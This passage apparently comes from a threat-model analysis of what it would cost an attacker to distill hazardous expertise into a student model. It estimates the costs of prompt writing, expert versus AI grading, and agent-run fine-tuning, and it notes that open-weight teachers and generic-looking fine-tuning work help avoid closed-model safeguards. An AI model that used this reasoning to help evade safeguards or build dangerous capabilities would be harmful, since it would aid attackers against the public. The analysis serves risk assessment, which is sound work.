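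Anyone can download an open-weight teacher, so a company's approval matters only for abilities that open-weight models lack. Closed models are ahead in some of the most hazardous subjects, but their safeguards restrict access to those abilities, so an attacker loses less by choosing an open-weight model.

An AI model can write prompts for about 25 cents each in subjects it understands and is willing to discuss. For other subjects, the attacker needs experts, who cost perhaps $200 per accepted question. Experts in a hazardous subject may refuse the work or report it, whatever the pay. An attacker who is also an expert could write the questions alone, but few people are both.

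Checking is the hardest of the four to replace with money. Having an expert grade all 20,000 responses in the middle 10,000-trace case would cost about $333,000, eight times the rest of the budget. An AI judge would cost $440 but may share the teacher's mistakes. An attacker without expertise also can't easily tell whether a hired expert is competent. Even an answer that is correct on paper may not work in practice, and a grader can't find that out by reading it.

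AI agents now supply much of the engineering skill that used to be scarce. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as well suited to running experiments and improving machine-learning scores with little pushing. A one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents in an example on Anthropic's price list. A session that used 50 times as many tokens would cost about $25, a quarter of the hourly rate assumed here for an expert. Commercial agents may refuse harmful work, but fine-tuning a model looks much the same whatever the subject, and open-weight agents can also do some of the work.

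An attacker needs knowledge of the subject to choose what to ask for and to notice when the student model is wrong. OpenAI's researchers thought a novice probably couldn't build some of the biology datasets in their study. If so, a larger budget would mostly buy a novice more traces of uncertain quality.

The objection is therefore strongest for projects with up to about 10,000 traces in subjects where only an expert can check the answers. It is weaker where a program can check them, as in parts of cybersecurity, because the attacker can buy most of what is missing or get an agent to do it. At 100,000 traces and above, money is also a limit for most individuals, who can't afford the middle budgets.
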